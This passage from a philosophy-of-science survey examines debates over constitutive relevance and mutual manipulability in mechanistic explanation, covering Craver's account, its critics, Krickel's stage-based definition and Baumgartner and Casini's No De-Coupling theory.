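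To obtain evidence, they add a fat-handedness criterion, which requires every intervention on the phenomenon to be a common cause of the phenomenon and at least one of its components. If the folding and the cell processes merely shared some causes, researchers should eventually find a way to make the plant fold without affecting those processes, which is impossible if the processes constitute the folding. Repeated failure to find such a way therefore supports constitution as the best explanation, though it never proves it. Baumgartner and Casini later turned this idea into a definition, the No De-Coupling theory.

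### Leuridan, Romero and Harbecke

Bert Leuridan identified a conflict between Craver's account and Woodward's theory in 2012, before Baumgartner and Gebharter did. He argued that, under Woodward's theory, anything one can manipulate by an ideal intervention is an effect of the thing intervened on. A whole and a part that are mutually manipulable must therefore cause each other. Leuridan accepts this result and treats constitutive relevance as a kind of causal relevance that holds between levels.

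Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this avoids the impossibility. If constitution can be causal, structure (A) is available, and a touch can affect the potassium through the folding. But the plant's folding then forms a causal loop with each of its components, and influence passes instantaneously in both directions between things that overlap. Anyone who accepts Lewis's principle that causes and effects must be distinct has to reject this. Leuridan's position also changes what the regularity account achieves, because Harbecke's part-whole clause would then only separate one kind of causation from another, rather than constitution from causation.

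Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, presents the difficulty as an inconsistent triad: Woodward's theory of causation, Craver's account of constitution, and the claim that causation between levels is incoherent. Romero argues that the inconsistency is only apparent, because the experiments that link levels are fat-handed and so do not show that one level causes changes in another.

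In Krickel's reconstruction, the resulting definition requires that every intervention on the phenomenon also change some component, and that every intervention on a given component also change the phenomenon. Krickel objects that the second requirement is too strong. If a phenomenon can come about in more than one way, some changes in a component will not affect it. A slight rise in the activity of a rat's NMDA receptors, for instance, might not change its memory. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this objection because their criterion applies only to interventions on the phenomenon.

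Harbecke shares the doubt about ideal interventions and leaves them out of his definition. Whether the potassium release is a non-redundant element of a sufficient condition for the folding does not depend on the routes by which a touch affects the two. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that Harbecke's account also fails to yield a distinctly non-causal relation, because it so closely follows an analysis of causation. They do not develop the point, and they grant that a part-whole condition in their own theory gives some support to the claim that constitution is not causal. Harbecke's part-whole clause should give his account at least as much support.

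### What the objection proves

If mutual manipulability is a definition, its 2007 form fails. Nothing satisfies condition (iii), so on the "if and only if" reading nothing is a component of anything. NMDA receptors, for example, would not be components of a rat's spatial memory.

The weaker wording of Craver's own passage only partly protects his account. If top-down interventions are impossible but bottom-up ones are not, his sufficient condition for relevance never applies, and the account cannot identify any components. If Baumgartner and Casini are right that suitable bottom-up interventions are impossible too, every part meets his condition for irrelevance, which is as absurd as the result for the stronger reading. A defender could keep the definition by adopting Woodward's looser notion of intervention, but would then have to accept that constitution is causal or amend the theory of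 causation as well.

The argument has much weaker consequences if mutual manipulability is not a definition, as Craver and colleagues maintain. What makes NMDA receptors components of navigation then doesn't depend on whether an ideal intervention on navigation is possible. Researchers can still put a rat in a maze and record from its hippocampus. They rarely achieve ideal interventions even when they study ordinary causes, and they still learn from the results.

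The problem about evidence does still arise when mutual manipulability is used as a test. A touch that set off both the folding and a chemical reaction that plays no part in it would give the same top-down result for the reaction as for the potassium. A blocker that stopped the reaction and also stiffened the leaves would give the same bottom-up result. With ordinary causes, better experimental control can in principle remove such doubts. Baumgartner and Casini argue that it cannot do so for constitution, because the manipulation affects both levels, and they direct the same criticism at Harbecke's difference tests. Anyone who treats mutual manipulability as a test therefore has to explain why fat-handed experiments can still count in favour of one part over another.

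## The reply that mutual manipulability was only ever a test

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich reply that Craver's critics ran together three questions, about meaning, evidence and metaphysics. They say that mutual manipulability answered only the epistemic question of what evidence is enough to show that a part is relevant. Craver had set aside the metaphysical question of what makes the part relevant, and they suggest that this may be why so many readers took his answer to cover both.

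If Craver and colleagues are right that mutual manipulability was only a test for constitution, the impossibility of ideal interventions on wholes has no bearing on what constitution is, but it still affects the test. As Harinen observed, the interventions fail to be ideal on either reading, and no part can pass a test that requires impossible interventions. So Craver and colleagues have to show both that the 2007 account was a test and that experimenters can carry it out.

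### What Craver claimed in 2007

Let B mean that manipulating the part changes the whole (bottom-up), T that manipulating the whole changes the part (top-down), and R that the part is constitutively relevant. In the passage that both sides cite, Craver makes two claims:

1. If B and T, then R.
2. If neither B nor T, then not R.

Claim 2 is logically equivalent to "if R, then B or T". So "B and T" is sufficient for relevance and "B or T" is necessary for it. Because these conditions differ, the two claims do not combine into an "if and only if". They leave open whether a part that passes in only one direction is relevant.

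In 2017 Baumgartner and Casini held that the claims did form a complete definition. Claim 2 would then have to read "if not both B and T, then not R", which is equivalent to "if R, then both B and T". Craver and colleagues reply that this puts the negation in the wrong place, since Craver wrote about parts for which neither B nor T holds.

Some of Harinen's examples from the brakes of a bicycle show how much the claims leave open. Squeezing the lever is the top-down manipulation.

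| Part | B | T | Verdict of claims 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake cable | Yes | Yes | Relevant |
| Mudguards (loose ones jam the brake, but braking doesn't loosen them) | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Speedometer (braking changes the reading, but switching it off doesn't affect the brake) | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Bottle cage | No | No | Irrelevant |

Baumgartner and Casini returned to the question in 2025, pointing out that Craver and colleagues' own formalization makes "B or T" necessary, so Craver can't have offered only a sufficient condition. That is correct, but it doesn't restore the definition. In a footnote, they also restate claim 2 as saying that a failure of mutual manipulability suffices for irrelevance, which repeats the 2017 misreading.

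Craver's wording favours the weaker reading. Craver and colleagues list four places in the book where he describes a sufficient condition, and note that his formal statements use "if" or "when" and never "only if". He also gave counterexamples to show that the condition is not necessary. Some readers still treat it as necessary. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes Craver's "if" and a few lines later says that it is "necessary and sufficient" to perform both kinds of experiment.

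Craver's own use of the account favours the stronger reading. Baumgartner and Casini cite his exclusion of blood flow in the brain, which passes T because cognitive tasks increase it, but fails B. Claims 1 and 2 don't settle whether such a part is relevant, so to rule it out Craver needs a further premise, that a part is relevant only if it passes B. He also excludes the heartbeat, which passes B but fails T, and this requires the premise that a part is relevant only if it passes T. Together with claim 1, these two premises entail the biconditional that Craver and colleagues disown. Craver also wanted to judge explanations by whether they describe "all and only" the relevant components, and claims 1 and 2 don't let him do that for mudguards and speedometers.

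Perhaps Craver regarded failure in one direction as good evidence of irrelevance, but not proof. That would make the book consistent, though he would still have relied on more than he stated.

The condition's logical form matters less to the main question than the dispute over it suggests. A merely sufficient condition can't be a definition, but a necessary and sufficient one can still be a test. An ideal litmus paper would turn red in all acids and in nothing else, but turning it red wouldn't be what makes them acids. Couch was right that Craver's talk of what suffices "to establish" relevance is about evidence, and the blood-flow passage is about evidence too. The book is best read as offering a test, though a more ambitious one than Craver and colleagues now admit.

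### Intervening on the input

Craver and colleagues redescribe what experimenters do in order to show that they can carry out the test. Craver's 2007 diagram showed the phenomenon as a large oval with its parts in another oval underneath. Craver and colleagues now think this picture is misleading in two ways. It suggests that every phenomenon is the activity of one bounded object, although two cells are involved when a signal crosses a synapse, and when a riverbank erodes there may be no definite object that does the eroding. It also blurs the difference between being part of an object and being a stage in a longer process.

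In the new picture a phenomenon is a process that begins with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout. The activities of the parts form a causal chain, or several branching chains, from one to the other. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away (the output) when something touches its head (the input). Sensory neurons, including one called ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles. The worm's ψ-ing "just is" this organized activity.

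A top-down experiment then involves no intervention on the whole. The experimenter touches the worm's head and records from ALML while the worm reverses:

intervention → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Baumgartner and Gebharter had considered three causal structures for a top-down intervention, and this is a fourth. None of its arrows runs between a whole and its part, and the intervention reaches the neuron only through the input. Bottom-up experiments work similarly. The experimenter changes the neuron's activity and observes the output, which is a later and separate event.

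This also deals with much of the worry that evidence from experiments on constitution is unavoidably fat-handed. In the Mimosa case, a drug that blocks the release of potassium might also stiffen the leaves in some other way, and so give a misleading result. But the release of potassium and the final position of the leaf are distinct events, so this is an ordinary problem of experimental control, and the experimenter can look for a drug without the side effect.

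Craver partly anticipated this redescription in 2007, when he wrote that one intervenes on a system's ψ-ing by providing the conditions under which it regularly ψs. He said the goal is to show that the part's activity is "causally between the inputs and outputs that constitute S's ψ-ing". But his formal conditions required an ideal intervention on ψ itself, and the critics were entitled to hold him to them.

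Harinen had worked out the proposal in detail in 2014, under the name "causal inbetweenness", which Craver suggested to him. He argued that mutual manipulability involves three variables rather than two. For the bicycle brake, they are the force on the lever, the movement of the cable and the pressure of the pads on the rim. In the top-down experiment, the investigator changes the force on the lever and observes the cable. In the bottom-up experiment, the investigator moves the cable, if necessary while squeezing the lever, and observes the pressure of the pads.

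Harinen concluded that causation can run from a higher level to a lower one, which Craver and colleagues reject. His main example is a neuron that receives a signal at one end and releases one at the other. The arrival of the signal supervenes on the states of perhaps a thousand receptors, so he places it at a higher level than any single channel in the cell's membrane. When the arriving signal opens a channel further along, he counts this as top-down causation. He also needs Woodward's looser notion of intervention, because nobody can change the signal without changing some receptors. Craver and colleagues avoid both results by placing the input and output outside the mechanism, at neither a higher nor a lower level than its parts. The experiments are the same on either view, and the disagreement is over whether the input and output can be assigned a level relative to the parts.

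### Matched interlevel experiments

The revised test is called matched interlevel experiments, or MIE. Craver and colleagues hold that four results are jointly sufficient to establish that a part is constitutively relevant:

1. Inhibition (CR1i): when the experimenter brings about the input while suppressing the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur. With ALML silenced, a worm touched on the head does not reverse.
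2. Stimulation (CR1e): when the experimenter stimulates the part, the output occurs. Current delivered to ALML makes the worm reverse.
3. Top-down activation (CR2*): when the experimenter brings about the input and the output follows, the part's activity occurs too. ALML fires as the touched worm reverses.
4. Matching: the activity in the bottom-up experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the top-down one, and the two fall within overlapping ranges.

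The first result shows that the neuron is needed for the touch to lead to the reversal. The second shows that the neuron can bring about the reversal, and the third that the touch normally drives the neuron. Together, they would usually expose a process that accompanies the behaviour without contributing to it. If touching a Mimosa also set off a chemical reaction that had nothing to do with the folding, the reaction would pass the third test but fail the second, because setting it off alone would not fold the leaves.

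The matching condition is there because two experiments can seem to concern the same activity when they don't. Suppose the neuron ALML responds to a touch with oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then makes it fire steadily at 80 spikes per second and sees the worm turn. Both the touch and the stimulation count as "activating" the neuron, but the second experiment doesn't show what the bursts do.

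The mismatch can also be one of degree. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster, and extreme overstimulation can kill the neuron. But brushing never drives the firing rate that high, so it doesn't follow that brushing kills neurons by making them fire. Craver and colleagues concede that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

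The 2007 account separately requires that X be part of S, but MIE does not. Craver and colleagues regard the requirement as redundant if S is just a name for whatever is involved in the ψ-ing.

They claim only that MIE is sufficient. It can miss components that have backups, such as a second kidney, and stable structures that don't respond to the input. Scientists can also establish relevance in other ways, for instance from the order of events or the fact that two molecules are on opposite sides of a membrane.

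### Causal betweenness as the definition

If mutual manipulability is only a test, we still need an account of what it tests for. Craver and colleagues hold that constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, meaning that a part's activity is relevant to ψ-ing because it lies causally between ψin and ψout. This is supposed to explain why MIE works, just as the chemistry of hydrogen ions explains why litmus works.

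They could have chosen the regularity account for this role, and they find its use of Mackie's conditions promising for general claims about types of mechanism, but they leave the combination to future work. They define betweenness as a relation between particular events, such as this touch, this firing and this reversal. So separating definition from test does not by itself make Craver's position a complement to Harbecke's. MIE and the regularity account are no longer rivals, since only the regularity account is a definition, but causal betweenness and the regularity account are both accounts of what constitution is.

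The notion of betweenness has a history. In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defined it by probabilities. Roughly, B is causally between A and C if:

- C is more probable given B than given A, so P(C|B) > P(C|A);
- once B is given, A makes no further difference to the probability of C, so P(C|A and B) = P(C|B).

Wesley Salmon objected that a cause can lie between two events and still make the outcome less likely. If a shot bounces off the referee's head and goes in, the bounce is a step between the kick and the goal, even though most such bounces would have made the shot miss.

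Craver and colleagues therefore require a productive process, in which the input contributes to producing the part's activity and that activity contributes to producing the output. They do not say exactly what production is, so their definition is incomplete. They acknowledge that theories of production have traditionally had trouble with mechanisms that work by inhibition or disconnection, which are common in biology.

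Craver and colleagues do say, though, that facts about what would happen under manipulation are "evidence for, rather than constitutive of, the productive continuity" in a mechanism. On Woodward's theory, these facts give causal claims their meaning. So they still use his experiments as evidence, but have dropped his account of what causal claims mean.

### Whether the new account still excludes anything

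In their 2025 critique, Baumgartner and Casini object that if MIE claims only that the four conditions are sufficient, failing one of them does not show that a part is not a component. MIE therefore gives no grounds for ruling out blood flow, or for criticizing an explanation that includes it. The main purpose of Craver's book was to tell good explanations from bad ones, and they conclude that the new account no longer serves that purpose.

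Baumgartner and Casini add that this matters in the debate over whether thinking can extend beyond the body. Smart argued in 2022 that MIE establishes that a wearable holographic device is a constituent of the human cognitive process of predicting protein structures. Others have recommended MIE for deciding where cognition ends. Baumgartner and Casini reply that a merely sufficient test can't settle that question fairly, because it can show that an outside object is part of a cognitive process but never that it isn't.

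This is right about MIE alone. But Craver and colleagues also offer a definition, which excludes whatever doesn't meet it. If preventing the extra blood flow leaves a person's performance unchanged, and nothing else has compensated, that is good evidence that the extra flow doesn't help to produce the performance. If it doesn't, it isn't causally between the task and the response, and so isn't a component. The full account can therefore exclude parts, provided it is clear what "causally between" means.

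### Whether constitution has become causation

Mutual manipulability was meant to provide a noncausal kind of explanation, in which whole and part depend on each other. Baumgartner and Casini argue that MIE provides no such explanation. The part depends on the input, the output depends on the part, and both relations are ordinary causation. Nobody manipulates the phenomenon itself, which is the way outputs depend on inputs. Tapping a worm on the head changes the input. To change the phenomenon, an experimenter would have to alter how the worm responds to taps, perhaps by rewiring its brain, and MIE involves no such experiment.

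Craver and colleagues have a partial defence, which is that causal facts can make it true that something is a part. A station belongs to a railway line because trains reach it from one terminus and continue to the other, but it is still a part of the line and not a stop before or after it. Similarly, a neuron's firing may belong to the worm's reversing because of its causes and effects, while still being related to the whole process as a part. The defence does not recover the two-way dependence or any need for a special method. On this account, researchers find a mechanism's components by finding causes, and they already have many techniques for that.

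Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, reaches the same conclusion from experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal. Şerban argues that experiments satisfying MIE show that one thing causally mediates between two others, and that they do not require a further relation of constitution. But Şerban does not think this defeats mechanistic explanation, and attributes its power to its methods for investigating complex causal structures at many scales.

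A model built from MIE contains an input, an output and the activities between them, but no variable for the worm's ψ-ing and no relation other than causation. Kistler objects that such a model is "flat". Worms, neurons and the channels in a neuron's membrane are at different levels, and a single causal chain can't represent the opening of a channel as part of a neuron's firing. He concludes that the account leaves only chains of activities at some fundamental level, if there is one.

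Craver and colleagues could reply that the definition can be applied again at a lower level. The neuron's firing has its own input and output, and the channels lie between them. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, a forthcoming reply to Kistler, Aizawa notes that Craver and colleagues do describe a level of input–output relations and a level of parts beneath it. Aizawa still thinks Kistler's objection stands if MIE is meant to describe how scientists work, because scientists believe in worms that reverse and neurons that fire, as well as in chains of smaller events.

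Aizawa also doubts that MIE describes the evidence scientists rely on. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane fixed and measured the current. The initial current flowed inward when the surrounding solution contained sodium, outward when they removed the sodium, and inward again when they restored it. They inferred that sodium ions were crossing the membrane because this best explained the pattern. With the techniques of the time, they could not manipulate the ion flow directly, nor could they measure it. Craver and colleagues can accept the case, because they allow for other kinds of evidence. But if much of the evidence for components is like this, MIE accounts for only some of what needs explaining.

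### Three readings of "causally between"

Baumgartner and Casini's most detailed criticism is of the definition. They identify three things Craver and colleagues might mean by "betweenness" and argue that none fits MIE.

On the path reading, a part is between the input and the output if some causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. MIE establishes this. The top-down experiment shows that the input affects the part, and either bottom-up experiment shows that the part affects the output, so the other bottom-up experiment and the matching condition are redundant.

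A path in this sense doesn't guarantee that the first variable influences the last. Baumgartner and Casini take an example from Neapolitan in which the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't bring testosterone below the threshold, there is still a path from the drug to hair growth, but taking the drug never makes hair grow. Similarly, the worm's neuron fires faster when it is touched with a hair, but the worm never dies as a result. Craver and colleagues introduced matching to exclude the worm case, so they presumably want more than a path.

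The process reading adds the missing requirement that, in at least one set of background conditions, the part's activity is both an effect of the input and a cause of the output. This reading agrees best with what Craver and colleagues say about production. Baumgartner and Casini object that, on this reading, MIE is too weak, because a part can meet all four conditions without ever passing on the input's influence.

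On the modulation reading, a part also counts if it affects how the input leads to the output, even when the input doesn't affect it. Craver and colleagues count some standing conditions as components, such as the fixed housing in which a bicycle's pedal axle turns, so Baumgartner and Casini attribute this reading to them. A burning match starts a forest fire only if there is oxygen, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there, so it is odd to call the oxygen causally between the match and the fire. And if standing conditions count, then gravity and mild temperatures count for almost any phenomenon.

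The obvious remedy is to admit standing conditions only if they are parts of the system. Baumgartner and Casini think Craver and colleagues cannot use this remedy, because it brings back the acting system S that the new picture was supposed to remove. That seems too strict. The 2007 interventions were impossible because they had to be interventions on the whole with respect to its parts, and one can require that components be parts of a bicycle without intervening on the bicycle's ψ-ing. However, the remedy would mean that the definition was no longer causal betweenness alone, and it would not help with phenomena such as erosion, where there may be no S.

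### A part that passes every test

To show that MIE is too weak on the process reading, Baumgartner and Casini construct a system with two routes from input to output. One runs through the part under test, φ, and the other through a second part, ω. Each of these, like the input and the output, is either on or off. The background conditions, which the experimenter does not control, can take three settings, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. Three rules govern the system, where each letter means that the item is on or that the setting obtains, and ↔ means "if and only if":

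- ω ↔ ψin
- φ ↔ δ₁ ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ψin)
- ψout ↔ (δ₁ ∧ ω ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ω)

The first rule makes ω copy the input in every setting. The behaviour of φ and of the output depends on the background:

| Setting | φ is on | The output is on | Successful experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always | When ω and φ are both on | Inhibition |
| δ₂ | Never, unless stimulated | When φ is on | Stimulation |
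| δ₃ | When the input is on | When ω is on | Top-down |

Suppose the experimenter happens to run the inhibition experiment in δ₁. Switching on the input turns on ω, and φ is already on, so the output comes on. Suppressing φ then turns the output off, as the first condition of MIE requires.

The stimulation experiment happens to take place in δ₂, where φ is off until the experimenter switches it on, and the output comes on with it. The top-down experiment takes place in δ₃, where switching on the input turns on φ, ω and the output together. Since φ has only one way of being on, its activity matches across the experiments, and all four conditions hold.

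Yet the input affects the output only through ω, never through φ. In δ₁ and δ₂ the input makes no difference to φ, and in δ₃ φ makes no difference to the output. Baumgartner and Casini confirm this with a standard test for causal routes, which involves blocking one route and checking whether the input still affects the output. Changing the input never changes the output when ω is held fixed, but it still does in δ₃ when φ is held off. On the process reading, ω is a component and φ is not, but MIE counts both as components.

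The construction is valid, but it refutes less than it may seem to, because it requires a different background for each experiment. If the experimenter compares each result with a control run, exactly one of the three experiments succeeds in each setting. In δ₁, for example, stimulating φ has no effect because φ is already on. If MIE required all the experiments to share the same background conditions, φ would not satisfy it.

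Craver came close to saying this in 2007. He required both the bottom-up and the top-down condition to hold "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", but the four conditions of 2021 omit this phrase. Restoring it, and taking it to mean one fixed background, would remove the counterexample. The test that Baumgartner and Casini recommend also needs a stable background, so MIE is not alone in requiring one.

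Craver, Glennan and Povich do not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 critique, so it is unclear whether they would accept this repair or prefer another reading of betweenness. On the modulation reading, φ might even be a real component, since in δ₁ it behaves like a standing condition in that it is always on and the output can't occur without it.

The repair is also harder to apply in a laboratory than to state. An experimenter may record from a neuron in a moving animal and stimulate the same type of cell in a slice of tissue, where the temperature, the surrounding chemicals and the signals from other cells all differ. Before combining the two results, the experimenter needs reason to think that none of these differences acts as Δ does here, switching one link of the chain on and another off.

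## Definitions rebuilt from interventions: Krickel, Baumgartner and Casini

Craver, Glennan and Povich answered the charge of impossible interventions by presenting mutual manipulability as a test for constitution. Others accepted the charge but still tried to define constitution through interventions. Krickel keeps Craver's two-way manipulation but applies it to stages of the phenomenon instead of the whole. Baumgartner and Casini reverse Craver's idea and define components by a kind of intervention that nobody can perform. Both proposals compete directly with the regularity account because they too are meant to define constitution.

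### Krickel's stages

Phenomena take time, although the single letter ψ doesn't show this. In Krickel's version of the water-maze case, a mouse enters the pool, swims in one direction, turns, and finally finds the platform. She calls these stages "temporal acting-entity-parts" of the navigating, because in each one the same mouse is doing something for part of the time the navigating takes. The hippocampus generating a map is a "spatial acting-entity-part", because the hippocampus is a smaller thing inside the mouse and is active while the mouse navigates.

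The main argument against causation between wholes and parts is that they overlap. But a left turn at time t₂ doesn't overlap with hippocampal activity at t₃, even though both belong to the same navigating. The turn can therefore cause the activity, and the activity can cause the mouse to find the platform at t₄. On Krickel's definition, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if and only if:

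- (i) S's ψ-ing has X's φ-ing among its spatial acting-entity-parts;
- (ii) at least one temporal acting-entity-part of the ψ-ing causes the φ-ing;
- (iii) the φ-ing in turn causes at least one temporal acting-entity-part of the ψ-ing.

Conditions (ii) and (iii) are causal claims in Woodward's sense. Krickel uses his looser notion of intervention because changing a stage of the mouse's behaviour also changes what the mouse's parts are doing at that moment. To avoid counting constitution as causation under this notion, she requires causes and effects to be wholly distinct events. The hippocampal activity and the navigation as a whole are not wholly distinct, so the relation between them is not causal, even though it depends on causal relations between the activity and particular stages of the navigation.

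We can test whether the hippocampal activity at t₃ was a component by asking what two interventions would have changed. Putting the mouse into the pool at a different place would presumably have made other neural representations active at t₃. Altering the activity at t₃ would probably have made the mouse find the platform later. So the activity was a component. The activity of a normal stomach at t₃ fails both tests.

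The definition applies to particular events, and nobody can intervene on a swim that is already over. Krickel therefore suggests comparing swims that differ only in the hippocampal activity, or only in where the mouse started, and repeating this with many animals before generalizing. The repetition matters because an individual animal may be atypical. In her example, a mouse has a weak stomach that growls whenever it moves quickly, and the growling affects how it moves. The growling is then constitutively relevant to that mouse's movements, but not to the movements of mice in general.

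### What Krickel's account gains and misses

Krickel developed this account because she found fault with the definitions by Romero and by Baumgartner and Gebharter, which are based on fat-handed interventions. She objects that Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion describes a whole set of components but doesn't specify which individual parts belong to it. For example, it doesn't explain why the windscreen that the huge hammer broke is not a component of the car's driving.

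She also objects that if every intervention acts on both levels at once, top-down and bottom-up experiments no longer differ. Craver had relied on that difference to exclude the heartbeat.

Krickel's other main objection is to representing the whole phenomenon with one variable. An action potential, for example, rises, peaks and declines, and a refractory period follows. Different components matter at different times. A model with a single variable can show that a component is relevant to the action potential, but not which phase it helps to explain. Krickel's definition therefore gives each phase its own variable.

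Her definition is also easier to apply than one that quantifies over every possible intervention. Two successful interventions are enough, so finding components is only as hard as finding causes.

However, the definition may not exclude the heart either. Hard swimming at one moment makes a mouse's heart beat faster at the next, and if the heart had not sped up, the mouse might have reached the platform later. The heartbeat would then meet all three conditions. Krickel could reply that the heartbeat is a component of the mouse's swimming but not of its remembering. That is plausible, but she divides into stages what the whole mouse does in the pool, which includes both swimming and remembering.

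Krickel herself raises another difficulty. A component that is active during the very first stage of the phenomenon seems to have no earlier stage to cause it, and one active during the last stage has no later stage to affect. She proposes dividing these stages further until one slice comes before or after the component's activity. This works for a component that becomes active slightly after the phenomenon begins, but not for one whose activity starts at exactly the same moment, because no slice of the phenomenon comes before that.

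### The No De-Coupling theory

Craver's 2007 definition failed because whatever changes a phenomenon also changes at least one of its constituents by a separate route. Baumgartner and Casini begin with this result and take it to distinguish constitution from causation. An experimenter can in principle change an effect without changing its cause, but cannot change a phenomenon without changing at least one of its constituents.

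The converse does not hold, because under supervenience a constituent can change while the phenomenon stays the same. The definition therefore quantifies over causes of the phenomenon rather than causes of its parts.

Baumgartner and Casini published the No De-Coupling theory (NDC) in 2017, and their 2025 restatement separates it into four conditions. On this theory, φ₁ is constitutively relevant to ψ if and only if there is a set of variables V that contains ψ and also a smaller set Φ = {φ₁, …, φₙ}, such that:

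1. **Parthood:** whenever the members of Φ jointly take some values, what they represent is part, in space and time, of an instance of ψ.
2. **Coupling:** any variable in V that causes ψ also causes some member of Φ by a separate route.
3. **Minimality:** if any member is removed from Φ, Coupling no longer holds for the rest.
4. **No De-Coupling:** adding further variables to V cannot break the coupling between Φ and ψ.

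In Baumgartner and Casini's example of a cruising car, the constituents are the running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle and the turning wheels. An accident that stops the car may also warp its ashtray, and is then a common cause of both. But the accident also damages the engine, so Coupling still holds if the ashtray is left out of Φ. The air conditioning can likewise be left out, because anything that changes both it and the cruising also changes the engine. Baumgartner and Casini can therefore use minimality to answer Krickel's question about the windscreen.

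The fourth condition excludes coincidences. Two variables may share every cause studied so far only because researchers have studied few causes. If the link is a coincidence, adding more causes to the model should eventually reveal one that changes the first variable but not the second. No such cause exists if the link is constitutive.

A part counts as a constituent if it belongs to at least one suitable set. Baumgartner and Casini therefore count both kidneys as constituents of the body's fluid regulation, even if no minimal set contains both. They exclude the fixed housing of a bicycle's pedal axle because pedalling does not affect the housing and, they hold, the housing shares no causes with the bicycle's movement.

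Minimality causes trouble when components form a chain, though. It requires that each constituent be affected by some cause of the phenomenon that affects no other member of the set. Suppose the phenomenon is the car's motion and the wheels never slip. Then nothing can change the motion without changing how the wheels turn, so the wheels satisfy Coupling by themselves and the engine is redundant. The engine might belong to another minimal set, but that set would also have to cover causes that act directly on the wheels, such as the brakes. It would therefore seem to need a member near the end of the chain. Changes in the engine would affect that member too, so the engine would again be redundant.

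Baumgartner and Casini could avoid this by taking the phenomenon to be the whole process of cruising, so that a change in the engine might alter the cruising before it affected the wheels. They would then have to show that some cause of the cruising affects the engine but never the wheels. This is close to Krickel's complaint that representing the phenomenon with a single variable obscures the timing of events within it.

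### Why the inference has to be to the best explanation

NDC still faces the problem Baumgartner and Gebharter raised, that a purely causal model fits the same data as a model with constitution.

Baumgartner and Casini propose that researchers keep adding causes to the model and varying the background conditions. If they discover a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any member of Φ, then Φ is not a constituting set, although one of its members might still belong to one. If they keep failing to discover such a cause, the purely causal model still fits the data but doesn't explain the failures. Constitution would explain them, since it implies that no such cause exists. The researchers may then infer constitution as the best explanation.

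Baumgartner and Casini offer no general rule for how many failures are enough. They also deny that a crucial experiment for constitution is possible, even in an ideal laboratory. They think one is possible for causation, because if Y changes when an experimenter changes X and holds every other cause fixed, X is causally relevant to Y. Establishing constitution would require proving that something is impossible, which no finite series of experiments can do.

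Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way. She adds that if a purely causal model is always available, it is unclear why anyone should look for a further relation. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the causal model leaves the failures unexplained. This answer has some force, but the explanation comes from an assumption both sides already accept, that the phenomenon supervenes on its parts. The experiments add evidence about which parts it supervenes on.

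Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the form of their definition supports the view that constitution isn't causal. On most theories of causation, X causes Y if something exists, such as a possible intervention on X that changes Y, and X is causally irrelevant to Y if no such thing exists. NDC also defines constitution by an absence. This is weak evidence, because a causal notion can be defined by an absence too. For example, being the only cause of a fire requires that no other cause exists. The Parthood condition supports their view more directly, given the common assumption that parts do not cause their wholes.

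### Piccinini's shopping cart

In the argument that leads to NDC, an intervention has two causal paths, one to the phenomenon and one to a component. Gualtiero Piccinini (2017), in the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, objects that there can't be two paths to things that are not wholly distinct. If he pushes a cart full of groceries, the groceries move because they are part of the loaded cart. If he reaches in and pushes a jug of milk, the whole cart moves because the jug is part of it. In each case there is only one push. He concludes that the critique of mutual manipulability fails, and that NDC also fails because it relies on separate paths.

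Baumgartner replied in the comments that the standard definition of a causal path is an ordered sequence of variables. The phenomenon and the component are different variables, so the paths to them are different. He also rejected the example because a cart and the groceries in it can causally affect each other, and he assumes that a phenomenon and its constituents cannot.

Piccinini then proposed that the path from the intervention is mixed, with one causal link and one constitutive link. Baumgartner asked for a definition of mixed paths and argued that, on Woodward's theory, the intervention would still cause both variables. Krickel suggested in the same discussion that the number of paths doesn't matter much. The critique requires only that the intervention must change both variables although neither causes the other.

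Her suggestion protects NDC, because one can rewrite Coupling to say that every cause of the phenomenon also changes some member of Φ, without mentioning separate paths, and leave the other conditions as they are. It does less to protect the critique of Craver. An ideal intervention must not reach the second variable by a route that bypasses the first, but a top-down intervention doesn't break this rule if a mixed path through the phenomenon counts as a single route to the component. Piccinini's objection therefore weakens the argument against mutual manipulability more than it weakens NDC.

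### Serban and Holm on laboratory practice

Baumgartner and Casini had left open whether their theory describes how scientists reason. Serban and Holm examined this by looking at experiments on long-term potentiation (LTP) and memory, and concluded that NDC describes those experiments better than mutual manipulability does.

In the 1980s Morris and colleagues found that AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, impaired rats' learning in the water maze at doses that also blocked LTP. But in 1995 another team gave AP5 to rats that had already trained in a different room, and these rats learned the new task. Perhaps the drug had impaired movement, and the untrained rats had to cope with this before they could learn.

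Other methods gave equally mixed results. If learning depends on strengthening synapses, it should fail once electrical stimulation has strengthened them all as far as possible. A 1989 experiment seemed to confirm this, but in a 1993 experiment the animals with more LTP after stimulation learned better. Some mice in which researchers could not induce LTP still learned the water maze.

According to Serban and Holm, neuroscientists are in effect trying to separate LTP from learning, and their confidence that LTP is a component of learning depends on whether they keep failing to separate the two. If a matched pair of top-down and bottom-up experiments were enough, researchers should have settled the question long ago. Instead, they call for more experiments, though they accept causal models of LTP itself more readily.

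The evidence fits NDC less closely than this suggests. If a rat learns while its LTP is blocked, then learning can change without LTP. But other processes in the rat's brain may have changed as it learned, so this breaks the coupling only if LTP is the sole member of Φ. Serban and Holm acknowledge part of this when they say that such results would not exclude a different form of LTP.

Caution about side effects could also explain why neuroscientists want more experiments. Researchers worried that AP5 might impair learning by affecting movement, and they would have the same worry if they were studying an ordinary cause.

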